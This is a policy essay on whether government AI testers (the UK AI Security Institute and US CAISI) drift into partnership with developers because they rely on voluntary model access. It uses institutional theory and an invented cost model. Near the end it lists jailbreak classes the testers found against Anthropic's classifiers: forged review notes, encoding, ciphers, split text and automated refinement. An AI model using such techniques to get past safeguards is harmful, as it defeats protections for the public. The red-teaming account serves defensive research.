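# How reliance on voluntary access can turn government AI testers into developers' partners

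## How government AI testers get access to unreleased models

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and test their own products. Two government bodies set up since November 2023 also test these models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the smaller Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. They also look for weak safeguards, which let users get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

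Both bodies need developers' permission to test unreleased models. Developers can refuse to hand models over, or stop handing them over, without breaking any law. This voluntary access has given government scientists an early look at many systems, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists criticisms of such bodies, including a relationship with industry that was "productively close but might affect their impartiality".

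Some people who follow the two bodies think that relying on voluntary access gradually turns an independent tester into a source of credibility for developers, or into their partner. Others reply that without developers' cooperation there would be nothing to test. Another argument is that governments, which fund and direct these bodies, change them far more than developers do.

### Origins, names and money

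In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from about a year after the founding, gives the mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

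The American body dates from the same month as the British one. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes the body's original task as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems, with tests and guidelines that would "help accelerate safe AI innovation". Its task therefore included some promotion of the industry from the start, and any later claim that it strayed from its purpose has to account for that.

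The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, as it redirected the body's work, and by autumn 2026 the name had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It formally remains in the Commerce Department, but who runs it is less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), citing two former officials, adds that the centre's own officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

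The two bodies differ greatly in size. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported that the British body had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The US body's annual budget is still only about an eighth of AISI's. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts AISI's 2025 funding at £240 million and its annual budget at about £66 million, while the Associated Press puts the US body's budget at $10 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then promised AISI a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

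CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to write it into law, but none had passed as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its mission therefore depends largely on whoever controls the executive branch.

### From agreement to report

Every government test of an unreleased model depends on an agreement with the developer. The American institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. A spokesperson quoted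 in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the older partnerships "ongoing", under updated memoranda.

According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, research, exchange of information, testing in classified settings and "driving voluntary product improvements". The announcement also names CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and best practice on commercial AI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

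These announcements describe the agreements without reproducing them. They do not define a "major" model or specify a minimum number of days for a test, any consequence for a developer that declines, or whether a developer must consent before CAISI publishes. Even less is public on the British side. An AISI letter quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us* mentions "long-standing arrangements" with major developers but gives no details.

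AISI's *Early lessons* is the most useful guide to what happens after an agreement is signed, though it describes a pilot and, in places, what the institute wanted rather than what it always got. Staff design the evaluation before they receive the model. They write down the tasks, scoring rules, baselines and general form of the claims they expect to make, and research directors and outside advisers review the draft. AISI likens this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing an analysis before seeing the data. AISI says it works this way because time may be short before release. Planning ahead probably also helps independence, because it is harder to quietly soften a conclusion once colleagues have agreed what the report should look like. To maintain secrecy, AISI gives each company and each exercise its own code name and shares sensitive information only with people on a named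 list.

The form of access determines what a test can find. The public version of a model is trained to refuse harmful requests and often has filters around it. If a tester has only that version and it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have given the answer. AISI therefore asks for both the version meant for release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. Staff can then measure dangerous abilities on the helpful-only version and the strength of the safeguards on the release version. AISI also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses.

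Besides the model, AISI wants to talk regularly with the engineers who know the system best and to see the developer's internal test results. It also wants to protect its tests, for instance with a guarantee that the developer will not log the questions, since a developer that kept them could train its next model on the answers. How much of this each developer grants is not public. NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that sometimes they do not, but it does not say which developers or when.

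AISI sorts its tests by depth:

- Light tests are automated. A second model marks answers to banks of questions against experts' rubrics, or the model under test works as an agent, for instance hunting for a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and AISI has low confidence that they reach the limit of what a model can do.
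- Standard tests follow when the light ones show a relevant jump in ability. Staff spend one to two weeks on new attacks and on ways to draw out skills that the automated tests missed.
- Elevated tests take several weeks. Specialists probe the model at length, and researchers may run an uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search.

A developer that chooses the handover and release dates therefore also decides how thoroughly the government can test the model. Ten days would allow the light tests and perhaps some of the standard ones, but would hardly be enough for an uplift study. AISI has considered doing most of the work on earlier "proxy" versions of a model, which would ease the time pressure, but it says that how similar a proxy must be to the released model is an open question.

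Testers send their results to the developer before the model is released. AISI gives the example of reporting an attack that defeats a safeguard, so that the company can repair the safeguard. In the US, evaluators from other agencies comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The developer decides what to do with the advice.

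Outsiders see little of this process, as an early case shows. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic, in its June 2024 launch announcement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, said it had given the model to the British institute before the launch, and that the institute had completed its tests and shared the results. When Araujo and colleagues looked that autumn for signs that the American institute had started evaluation work, they cited the same announcement as their evidence.

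Publication is the least documented step. AISI reported results for four models from major companies in its first year, and it has said that it must work out with companies how much to share without exposing its full methods. Its account contains no rule on whether a developer may object to a report. In the US, administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments and to take down its announcement of the May agreements, while it went on testing internally, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The White House can evidently stop CAISI from publishing, but the public terms do not settle whether a developer could also do so.

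### What neither body can do

Neither AISI nor CAISI can require developers to provide a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that a White House request interrupted its early access for 17 days that autumn. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. After testing resumed, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

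The testers have some leverage even without legal power. Araujo and colleagues suggest that a government body can probably negotiate better access than a private one, because companies that refuse a government request may face stricter rules later. They also think the institutes have avoided a good deal of bureaucracy and political conflict by not having regulatory powers.

Neither body can block a release. The British committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment. It wants to give that power to a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The announced terms of CAISI's agreements provide only for voluntary improvements.

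The third limit is scientific. AISI says that the field is too young for its tests to serve as certificates of safety. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a model that fails a dangerous task may only have lacked the right prompt, tool or extra training. The institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the full ability that a determined attacker might reach. "AISI tested this model" is therefore a much weaker claim than "AISI found this model safe", but a casual reader may take the first to mean the second. That confusion makes legitimation possible, where a developer gains credibility or legal relief because the government tested its model, whatever the test achieved.

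### Conversion, drift, layering and capture

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and James Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) use "conversion" for cases in which people turn an existing institution to purposes other than its founders'. Thelen's best-known example is German apprenticeship. An 1897 law gave craftsmen's chambers control over training, partly to prop up small artisans against the labour movement. Decades later, the same framework supported an industrial training system that the unions helped to run.

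Drift occurs when circumstances change around rules that nobody has rewritten or redirected, so that the rules have a different effect. Jacob Hacker argued in 2004 that American welfare programmes with largely stable rules came to protect families less as jobs and households changed. Layering means adding new tasks or rules to old ones, as when a government sets up private pension accounts beside a public scheme. The addition may eventually deprive the original of money or support, even if nobody rewrites the original.

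The distinction affects what counts as evidence about a testing body. CAISI has $10 million, the same as in 2024, while models have become far more capable and the number of developers with announced agreements has risen from two to five. If its scrutiny has become less thorough for that reason, the cause is drift. Its added role as the industry's contact point is layering, as long as the tests continue as before. Mission conversion would mean that the tests themselves now served a different purpose, for instance if CAISI began choosing what to examine based on what would help American companies sell their products.

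AISI is a harder case because partnership was part of its mission early on. *Early lessons* says that outside evaluators can check companies' claims independently and choose which risks to examine without a conflict of interest. It also says that they improve safety by acting as a "constructive partner" to developers. Close technical work with OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore be a sign that AISI had changed from a tester into a partner only if it no longer provided an independent check.

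Regulatory capture is a narrower charge that blames the industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it as a process in which an industry's own intent and action repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. They wrote partly out of impatience with people who allege capture whenever an agency does something they dislike, and their test puts the burden of proof on the accuser. The accuser must state what the public interest is, in terms that others can dispute, and show that regulation shifted away from it and towards what the industry wants. The accuser must also show that the industry acted to bring about the shift and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

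AISI and CAISI do not regulate, so the test for capture has to be adapted to look for shifts in what they examine, how hard they look and what they tell the public. It still requires that industry action caused the shift, which matters in judging CAISI's silence since June 2026. That silence is a clear shift away from the public interest if the public interest includes published results. But officials ordered the halt, and the Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was among the companies urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power. On that evidence, the episode would fail the test for capture, though it might be a step towards conversion.

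### How a converted tester would behave

Suppose a developer offers a testing body nine days with a new model and plans to launch it on the tenth day. The model's safeguards are in place, and the developer provides no helpful-only version. All three kinds of tester might accept, since nine days of access are better than none.

An independent tester runs the tests it can and tells both the developer and its own ministers that it could not judge the model's full ability. If the developer announces that the government tested the model, the tester says publicly how limited the test was. After the launch it keeps testing the public version, which it can do without an invitation, though it still lacks access to the version without safeguards.

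A tester that had come to lend legitimacy to a developer's launches might run exactly the same tests. But when the developer cited them in its launch material, the tester would not mention that it had only nine days to test or that its access was incomplete. Over several launches, it would come to accept whatever testing period suited the company, because the tests' value to the developer would no longer depend on their depth.

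A tester that had become a partner would choose which risks to test based on the developer's needs and count fixes as its successes, and neither it nor the company would disclose flaws that the company chose not to fix. It could still do excellent technical work in the same nine days. It might find a serious flaw and work with the company's engineers until they fixed it, and the public might well be safer as a result.

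Outsiders will find it hard to tell the three apart when access was good and the model did well, because each would have a short, favourable result to report. The differences appear when access was poor, or when a finding would embarrass the developer or delay a launch.

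## The case that dependence on developers changes a tester's mission

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) makes an early and forceful version of this case. The institute, a British think tank on data and AI, published it six months after the Bletchley summit and headed its central argument "Testing without teeth". Its staff had spoken to dozens of people working on evaluations in industry, universities and civil society. The institute said the voluntary system was already starting to break down, because some developers had not provided the models that AISI asked for. It also thought the system affected how tests were designed. Many evaluators told its staff that current methods suited companies better than the public or regulators. Commercial pressure inside a company favours tests of performance and of failings that would damage its reputation, even if other failings would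 do society more harm.

The Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI testing with drug regulation. Drug companies help regulators write standards, including how clinical trials measure success, but regulators decide whether a drug goes on sale. The institute argued that AI testing without legal powers is like testing a drug against standards set by the manufacturer alone. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It therefore wanted a law to give AISI and other regulators access to models, training data and documentation, and the power to block a release. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that a year later the institute was still asking who decides what "safe AI" means, as one of five tests it proposed for a planned British bill.

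The conclusion about approval powers seems too strong. Even if nobody can stop a launch, test results can help ministers decide whether to legislate, or warn the people who defend computer networks. The argument is also mostly about weakness, and a weak tester can still be independent. To show that dependence changes what a tester is trying to do, critics need to explain how developers come to influence its work.

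Research on regulatory capture suggests some ways that dependence on developers could change a tester's mission. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Interviewees in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Those in nine named information management, in which companies withhold what they know or release only what helps them.

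One interviewee described industry workshops that framed which AI harms officials should worry about. Another, a former congressional staffer, said companies like to argue about technical details because outsiders then have to use the companies' own figures, much as a critic of a military strategy has to argue from the military's statistics. Both could easily happen in testing. Government testers are better equipped for such arguments than most officials, but they still rely on developers' engineers to explain an unfamiliar model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to companies that have a stake in the answer.

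However, most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and none thought companies were then trying to capture it by shaping the structure of government bodies. The interviews took place before the American institute had signed its first testing agreements. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They identified 27 ways it can happen and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. But they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and a count of instances in news stories partly reflects what journalists choose to cover. Neither study shows that developers have changed AISI or CAISI.

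### What gives a supplier control

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's resource dependence theory offers a more specific explanation. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), they argued that people who study an organisation should look at what it needs from outside, because whoever controls those resources can influence what it does. The theory builds on the sociologist Richard Emerson's idea, as summarised in Davis and Cobb's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009), that one party has power over another when it controls something the other values and cannot get elsewhere.

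According to lecture notes by Jaquette, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, Pfeffer and Salancik thought that dependence rests on three conditions:

- The resource is important to the organisation that needs it.
- The supplier has discretion over who gets it and how they may use it.
- The organisation has few alternatives.

A resource's importance depends on its share of everything the organisation uses and on whether the organisation could keep working without it. Unreleased models are only part of what AISI works with. It also does research, and by May 2024 it had released Inspect, a free software platform for running safety tests. It could continue much of this work if every developer stopped cooperating, but it could not warn ministers about a dangerous ability before the public gets the model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified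 creating AISI by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations" and by the sensitive knowledge that only governments can bring to national security tests. AISI would survive without early access, but it would do one of its main jobs much less well.

Developers have almost complete discretion over government testing, since they can refuse access and set the terms of any test. Jaquette contrasts them with power companies, which supply something every organisation needs but cannot simply refuse to sell it. Rost (2026) remarks in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AI companies' commitments are voluntary because the companies designed them that way. Governments could change this. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants Britain to enforce the promises that companies have already made about testing before release.

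Alternatives are also scarce, since only one company can supply a particular unreleased model. If ministers want to know whether OpenAI's next system can help someone attack a power grid, they cannot find out by testing Anthropic's. Released models are a partial substitute. AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes an April 2024 exercise on already-public models, covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous action. But criminals can use a public model as soon as AISI can, and the public version does not come with its safeguards removed.

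The theory therefore predicts that developers have considerable influence over a testing body's pre-release work and less over the rest. It also predicts that testers will be blunter about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, than about models they can see only by invitation. The second prediction would be hard to check, because many open-weight models come from China and an American or British body might have other reasons to be blunt about those.

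Dependence can run both ways. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies that only Fisher Body could supply in volume, while Fisher needed General Motors as its main customer. In AI testing, CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that government institutes have national security information that developers lack. Governments also buy AI systems and can pass laws about them, so a developer with power over a small testing body does not necessarily have power over the state behind it. In one of the two case studies in Pfeffer and Salancik's book, which concerns American defence contractors, the government had control.

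The evidence for the theory is also weaker than its fame suggests. Much of the early support came from industry-wide data on mergers and shared board members, and Davis and Cobb warn that such patterns may not hold for individual firms. One early finding about directors shared between competitors, which American law has banned since 1914, probably arose because the data grouped very different businesses together. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, discuss the worry that scholars use the theory as little more than an "appealing metaphor". The theory is still a useful guide to where developers' influence might appear, but it cannot be used to measure how strong that influence is.

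Companies can often escape dependence on a supplier by finding another or buying it. A testing body can do neither with a developer such as OpenAI, but it can sign agreements or give the developer some say in its work in return for cooperation. Davis and Cobb describe this last tactic, known as co-optation, as "trading sovereignty for support".

### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

The classic account of co-optation is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), about the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and generate electricity in a poor part of the American South. Private power companies opposed it, and it needed local support. It ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, in which better-off farmers had the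 most influence.

In Selznick's account, the colleges and their allies gained influence over the TVA's policy. The TVA gave up its plan to keep a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs because the farm interests wanted that land in private hands. It also sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies working in the valley, including the Soil Conservation Service. The colleges in turn helped protect the TVA's electricity programme. Throughout, the TVA's leaders called the arrangement democracy at the grass roots.

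Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible role, such as seats on a committee, but little power. In informal co-optation, it gives real power to people who could harm it, usually without admitting it. If developers influenced AISI, it would probably be through informal co-optation. They have no known seats on a board that decides what AISI tests, but their engineers explain the models and their managers set the conditions of access.

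Selznick's study suggests that a review of an AISI's test reports alone could miss signs that developers have co-opted it. The farm interests influenced the TVA's land policy and its relations with other agencies, although neither had much to do with the help the colleges gave in running its farm programme. A co-opted AISI might likewise publish sound test results while advising ministers against binding rules on developers, or staying out of disputes between developers and another regulator.

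The TVA comparison has limits. The agency kept building dams and selling electricity, so even by Selznick's account only part of its mission changed. Later scholars have also disagreed about the causes. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, puts more weight on the conflicts of the New Deal and on what its publisher calls "ruthless domination". If so, the TVA is a weaker example of an agency that slowly gave way to the people it needed. Its leaders could also look for allies elsewhere in the region, while AI testers can get an unreleased model only from its developer.

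### Independence by permission

A closer parallel is a study of the 2020 American election, in which Meta worked with university researchers on 17 planned papers about the political effects of its platforms Facebook and Instagram. The outside academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over research design and interpretation. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, interviewed 41 people and read its emails, drafts and governing documents. His report, "Independence by permission", appeared in *Science* in 2023.

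Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other projects should copy the arrangement. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained where Meta kept control. It could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Researchers could ask some users to deactivate their accounts or show them posts in a different order, but Meta would not let them invent new features to test whether these reduced polarisation. The researchers also never had users' raw data on their own computers.

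Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, the academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data, then explained that another team on the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. A government tester who does not know which internal results to ask for would be in much the same position.

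Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers recommended finishing the experimental papers first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. They had a good practical reason, since experiments needed less data from other sources and were quicker to analyse. The academics agreed. As a result, the first four papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner wrote that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected" the researchers' overall independence, according to a press digest from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said the academics had enjoyed "full operational and intellectual independence".

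This supports the critics' claim about the choice of topics, but it does not show that researchers become timid when they report. The academics refused to let Meta's publicity staff discuss how to describe the findings. When Meta wanted to release its own account of them early, the two lead academics objected and the company held it back. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that some of the scholars publicly disagreed with Meta's reading of the results after that account came out.

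They were better placed to do this than a government tester would be, because they had university jobs and other research to return to, and Meta had already provided most of what they needed. AISI needs developers to grant access voluntarily for every new model. A critical report on one model comes out while AISI's staff are arranging access to the next, often with the same people at the same company.

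### From dependence to a changed mission

Together, these accounts suggest how an independent tester's mission could slowly change, even without threats from developers or bad faith from officials. The change would probably begin with the choice of topics. Suppose a team has time either to test whether a model helps with dangerous biology or to check whether the developer follows its own rules for supervising AI agents inside the company. The developer is likely to welcome the biology tests, because they may reveal a flaw it can repair. For the other project, the team would need internal records and would have to judge managers' conduct. If the team chooses biology, it gets better access and produces something useful.

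After many such choices, the tester's programme would lean towards subjects on which it and the developers agree. This would be hard to detect from outside, because governments care most about biological weapons and cyber attacks, and a tester that picked its topics independently might choose them too. AISI's habit of planning its reports in advance would not help, because it does not affect which projects staff propose.

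Reports would then become more cautious. Without lying, the staff could describe a broken safeguard as "a weakness that the developer has since addressed" and leave out how little time it took to break. They could report the average across several companies' models, or wait until a newer model had made the result outdated. Some of this caution is justified, because a full account of an attack could help criminals copy it. But testers can always give such reasons, even for omissions that serve only to keep the developer happy.

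Managers would then start to measure success by access. A testing body has to justify its budget every year, and since it cannot count the disasters it prevented, it can point to the number of agreements signed and models tested. Both figures are useful, and publishing them does not reveal a body's motives. But they fall if developers withdraw and stay the same if the reports become blander, so a manager who is judged on them has a reason to see a blunt report as a risk and a good relationship with developers as an achievement.

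The last change is in what people believe the body is for. This fits what Emerson called cost reduction, in which, as Jaquette explains it, the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands becomes less painful. Staff who at first regretted holding back criticism may come to think that public criticism was never their job and that the purpose of testing is to help developers fix their models. New recruits learn this view from the start, while people who disagree leave or stop raising it.

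If Parliament gave AISI the right to demand access to any model, AISI's behaviour afterwards would show whether its mission had really changed. If its earlier caution had been a tactic to keep developers cooperating, it would have little reason to hold back and should become franker. If it stayed as cautious as before, a change of mission would be the better explanation.

A testing body could go through this whole sequence without any developer intending it. That would count as conversion but might not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires action by the industry. The sequence could also stop at any point. For example, ministers can judge the body on whether its warnings prove accurate, and scientists who care about their professional reputation may refuse to tone down a report.

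### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows why sensible officials might choose caution. Suppose that each test of an unreleased model is worth 10 to the public, and that publishing a frank report adds 4 because outsiders can learn from it and press the developer to do better. After each test, the testing body has a 5% chance of losing all later access if its reports are cautious, and a 25% chance if they are frank.

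Future tests count for slightly less than present ones, so each later test is worth 0.9 times the one before. The total value of a policy, V, is then

V = u + 0.9(1 − q)V,

where u is the value of one test, including any publication, and q is the chance of losing access afterwards. The last term is the discounted value of being in the same position next time, multiplied by the chance of still having access. Rearranging gives V = u ÷ [1 − 0.9(1 − q)].

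| Policy | Value of each test | Chance of losing access | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reports | 10 | 5% | about 69 |
| Frank reports | 14 | 25% | about 43 |
| Frank reports, no extra risk | 14 | 5% | about 97 |

A frank report is worth 40% more than a cautious one, but caution is much the better policy because it preserves access for longer. On average, a cautious body would complete 20 tests before losing access and a frank one only four. Frankness is the better policy only if a frank body's chance of losing access is below about 11%. If developers behave the same way whatever the body publishes, frankness is clearly best.

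The result also depends on how much the officials care about the future. If they valued each later test at less than about 0.69 of the one before, frankness would be the better choice even with a 25% risk. Caution therefore appeals most to conscientious officials who want the body to be doing useful work in ten years, and officials need not be corrupt or lazy to choose it.

Officials' beliefs about the risk matter as much as the risk itself. If they think frankness carries a 25% chance of losing access when the true figure is 5%, they will choose caution and get 69 instead of 97. They are also unlikely to discover the mistake, because a body that never publishes anything frank never sees how developers would respond.

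Among other simplifications, the calculation treats every frank report as equally valuable, though some findings matter far more than others. With these numbers, a cautious body should still make an exception whenever a single frank report would add more than about 12. The calculation also assumes that cautious reports keep their value. Caution would lose its advantage if ministers and the public learned to ignore those reports and the value of each test fell below about 6.

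A real testing body also would not lose everything at once. A quarrel with one developer need not end access to the others' models, and the body could still test public versions. If that remaining work were worth about 7 each time, a frank body would do as well as a cautious one. But a developer annoyed by a report does not have to withdraw access. It can take longer to answer questions or offer five days of access instead of ten, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

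The largest omission is the harm to the developer from withdrawing. The 25% in the example is fixed, but in reality it depends on a company's decision. A company that ends access after a critical report invites people to ask what it is hiding. It loses free work by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and foreign hackers that its own staff do not. It may also persuade legislators that voluntary access has failed. A rational company would withdraw only if it expected future reports to hurt it more than withdrawing would.

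Testing bodies can give developers more to lose by withdrawing. Emerson thought that a weaker party could improve its position by making the stronger one need it more, or by joining with others to leave the stronger one fewer alternatives. AISI could offer developers tests that nobody else can run. It could also promise in advance to announce when a developer withdraws, and agree with CAISI that neither would accept worse terms from a developer that had dropped the other. Ministers can also make withdrawal riskier for a developer by saying that they will legislate if cooperation fails. Ruling out legislation reduces that risk and gives officials at the testing body more reason to be careful about what they publish.

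## The case for voluntary cooperation

People who defend voluntary access mostly accept that testers need developers, but they think this dependence does less harm than critics fear and that a tester with legal powers would learn less. AISI describes its safeguard work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" that both inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure (AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*). According to NIST, Chris Fall, CAISI's director when it signed the May 2026 agreements, said that working with more companies would help it "scale our work in the public interest".

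Developers tend to agree. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems. Microsoft signed one of the May agreements, and its president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October 2026 that Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines, The Indian Express reports. All of these organisations have a stake in the present arrangement, so their approval is weak evidence for it, and their case has to rest on how cooperation improves a test.

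### Why a tester without powers might learn more

Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes can work better with companies if other agencies do the regulating. The institutes can then concentrate on the science and advise the regulators. Suppose OpenAI's engineers keep a list of attacks that still get past their safeguards. A regulator could use that list as evidence for a fine or a delayed launch, so the company's lawyers would want to review every line before sharing it. Giving it to AISI would, at worst, have the immediate result of a harder test.

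One gap in this argument is that if AISI passes what it learns to a regulator, developers will soon be as careful with AISI as they would be with the regulator, unless clear rules govern what it may pass on. Britain also does not have such a regulator yet. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that a single agency with both expertise and powers might write technically sounder rules. They did not compare what companies tell the two kinds of body, so their case remains an argument about incentives.

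The case for voluntary cooperation is plausible because some of the most useful information is hard to demand. A law can require a company to hand over a model or a named document, but it is much less useful for getting an engineer to mention a weakness that nobody has asked about. The academics who studied Meta's platforms had this problem even in a friendly project. A company would probably tell a tester less if the tester could also punish it.

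Developers also have reason to be cautious because giving outsiders access is a security risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes developers who restrict access because they fear theft or leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for a proper assessment. The paper, which Google supported, covers private evaluators, not government ones. But the fear should apply to any outsider, and a history of careful work together is one way to reduce it.

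Agreements can also change faster than statutes. CAISI drafted the May 2026 agreements to leave room for rapid advances in AI, and it renegotiated the older ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. A law passed in 2023 might have guaranteed access to chatbots but included nothing useful about AI agents that use a computer on someone's behalf, which CAISI was testing by mid-2025. The disadvantage is that either side can remove useful terms just as easily.

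Finally, refusing access has drawbacks for the developer. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, the *Financial Times* reported the decision and British officials' worry about a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic also lost a practical benefit of early testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but AISI misses the period when the company can change its safeguards before launch.

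Bad publicity gives developers a reason to cooperate, but it will not outweigh every reason to refuse. It was evidently not enough to stop Anthropic. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal by the company within a month, though by then the White House had reportedly asked it to hold models back.

### The joint safeguard work of 2025

The best evidence for voluntary cooperation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both let government scientists attack their safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. The companies described this work in separate posts on 12 September 2025.

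Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is mainly about its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters designed to detect jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). AISI and CAISI tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. It also shared the design of the safeguards, their known vulnerabilities and its detailed rules on prohibited content.

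The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a message got through, but the testers could also tell when a failed message had come closer than the last one, and keep improving it. At critical points the two sides were in touch every day.

Some of the attacks they found were universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests.

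| What the government testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False notes in a message, such as a claim that a human had reviewed it, got past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges by encoding them | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and substituted characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection |
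| Harmful text passed through when split into innocent-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system refined a weaker attack into a universal jailbreak | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

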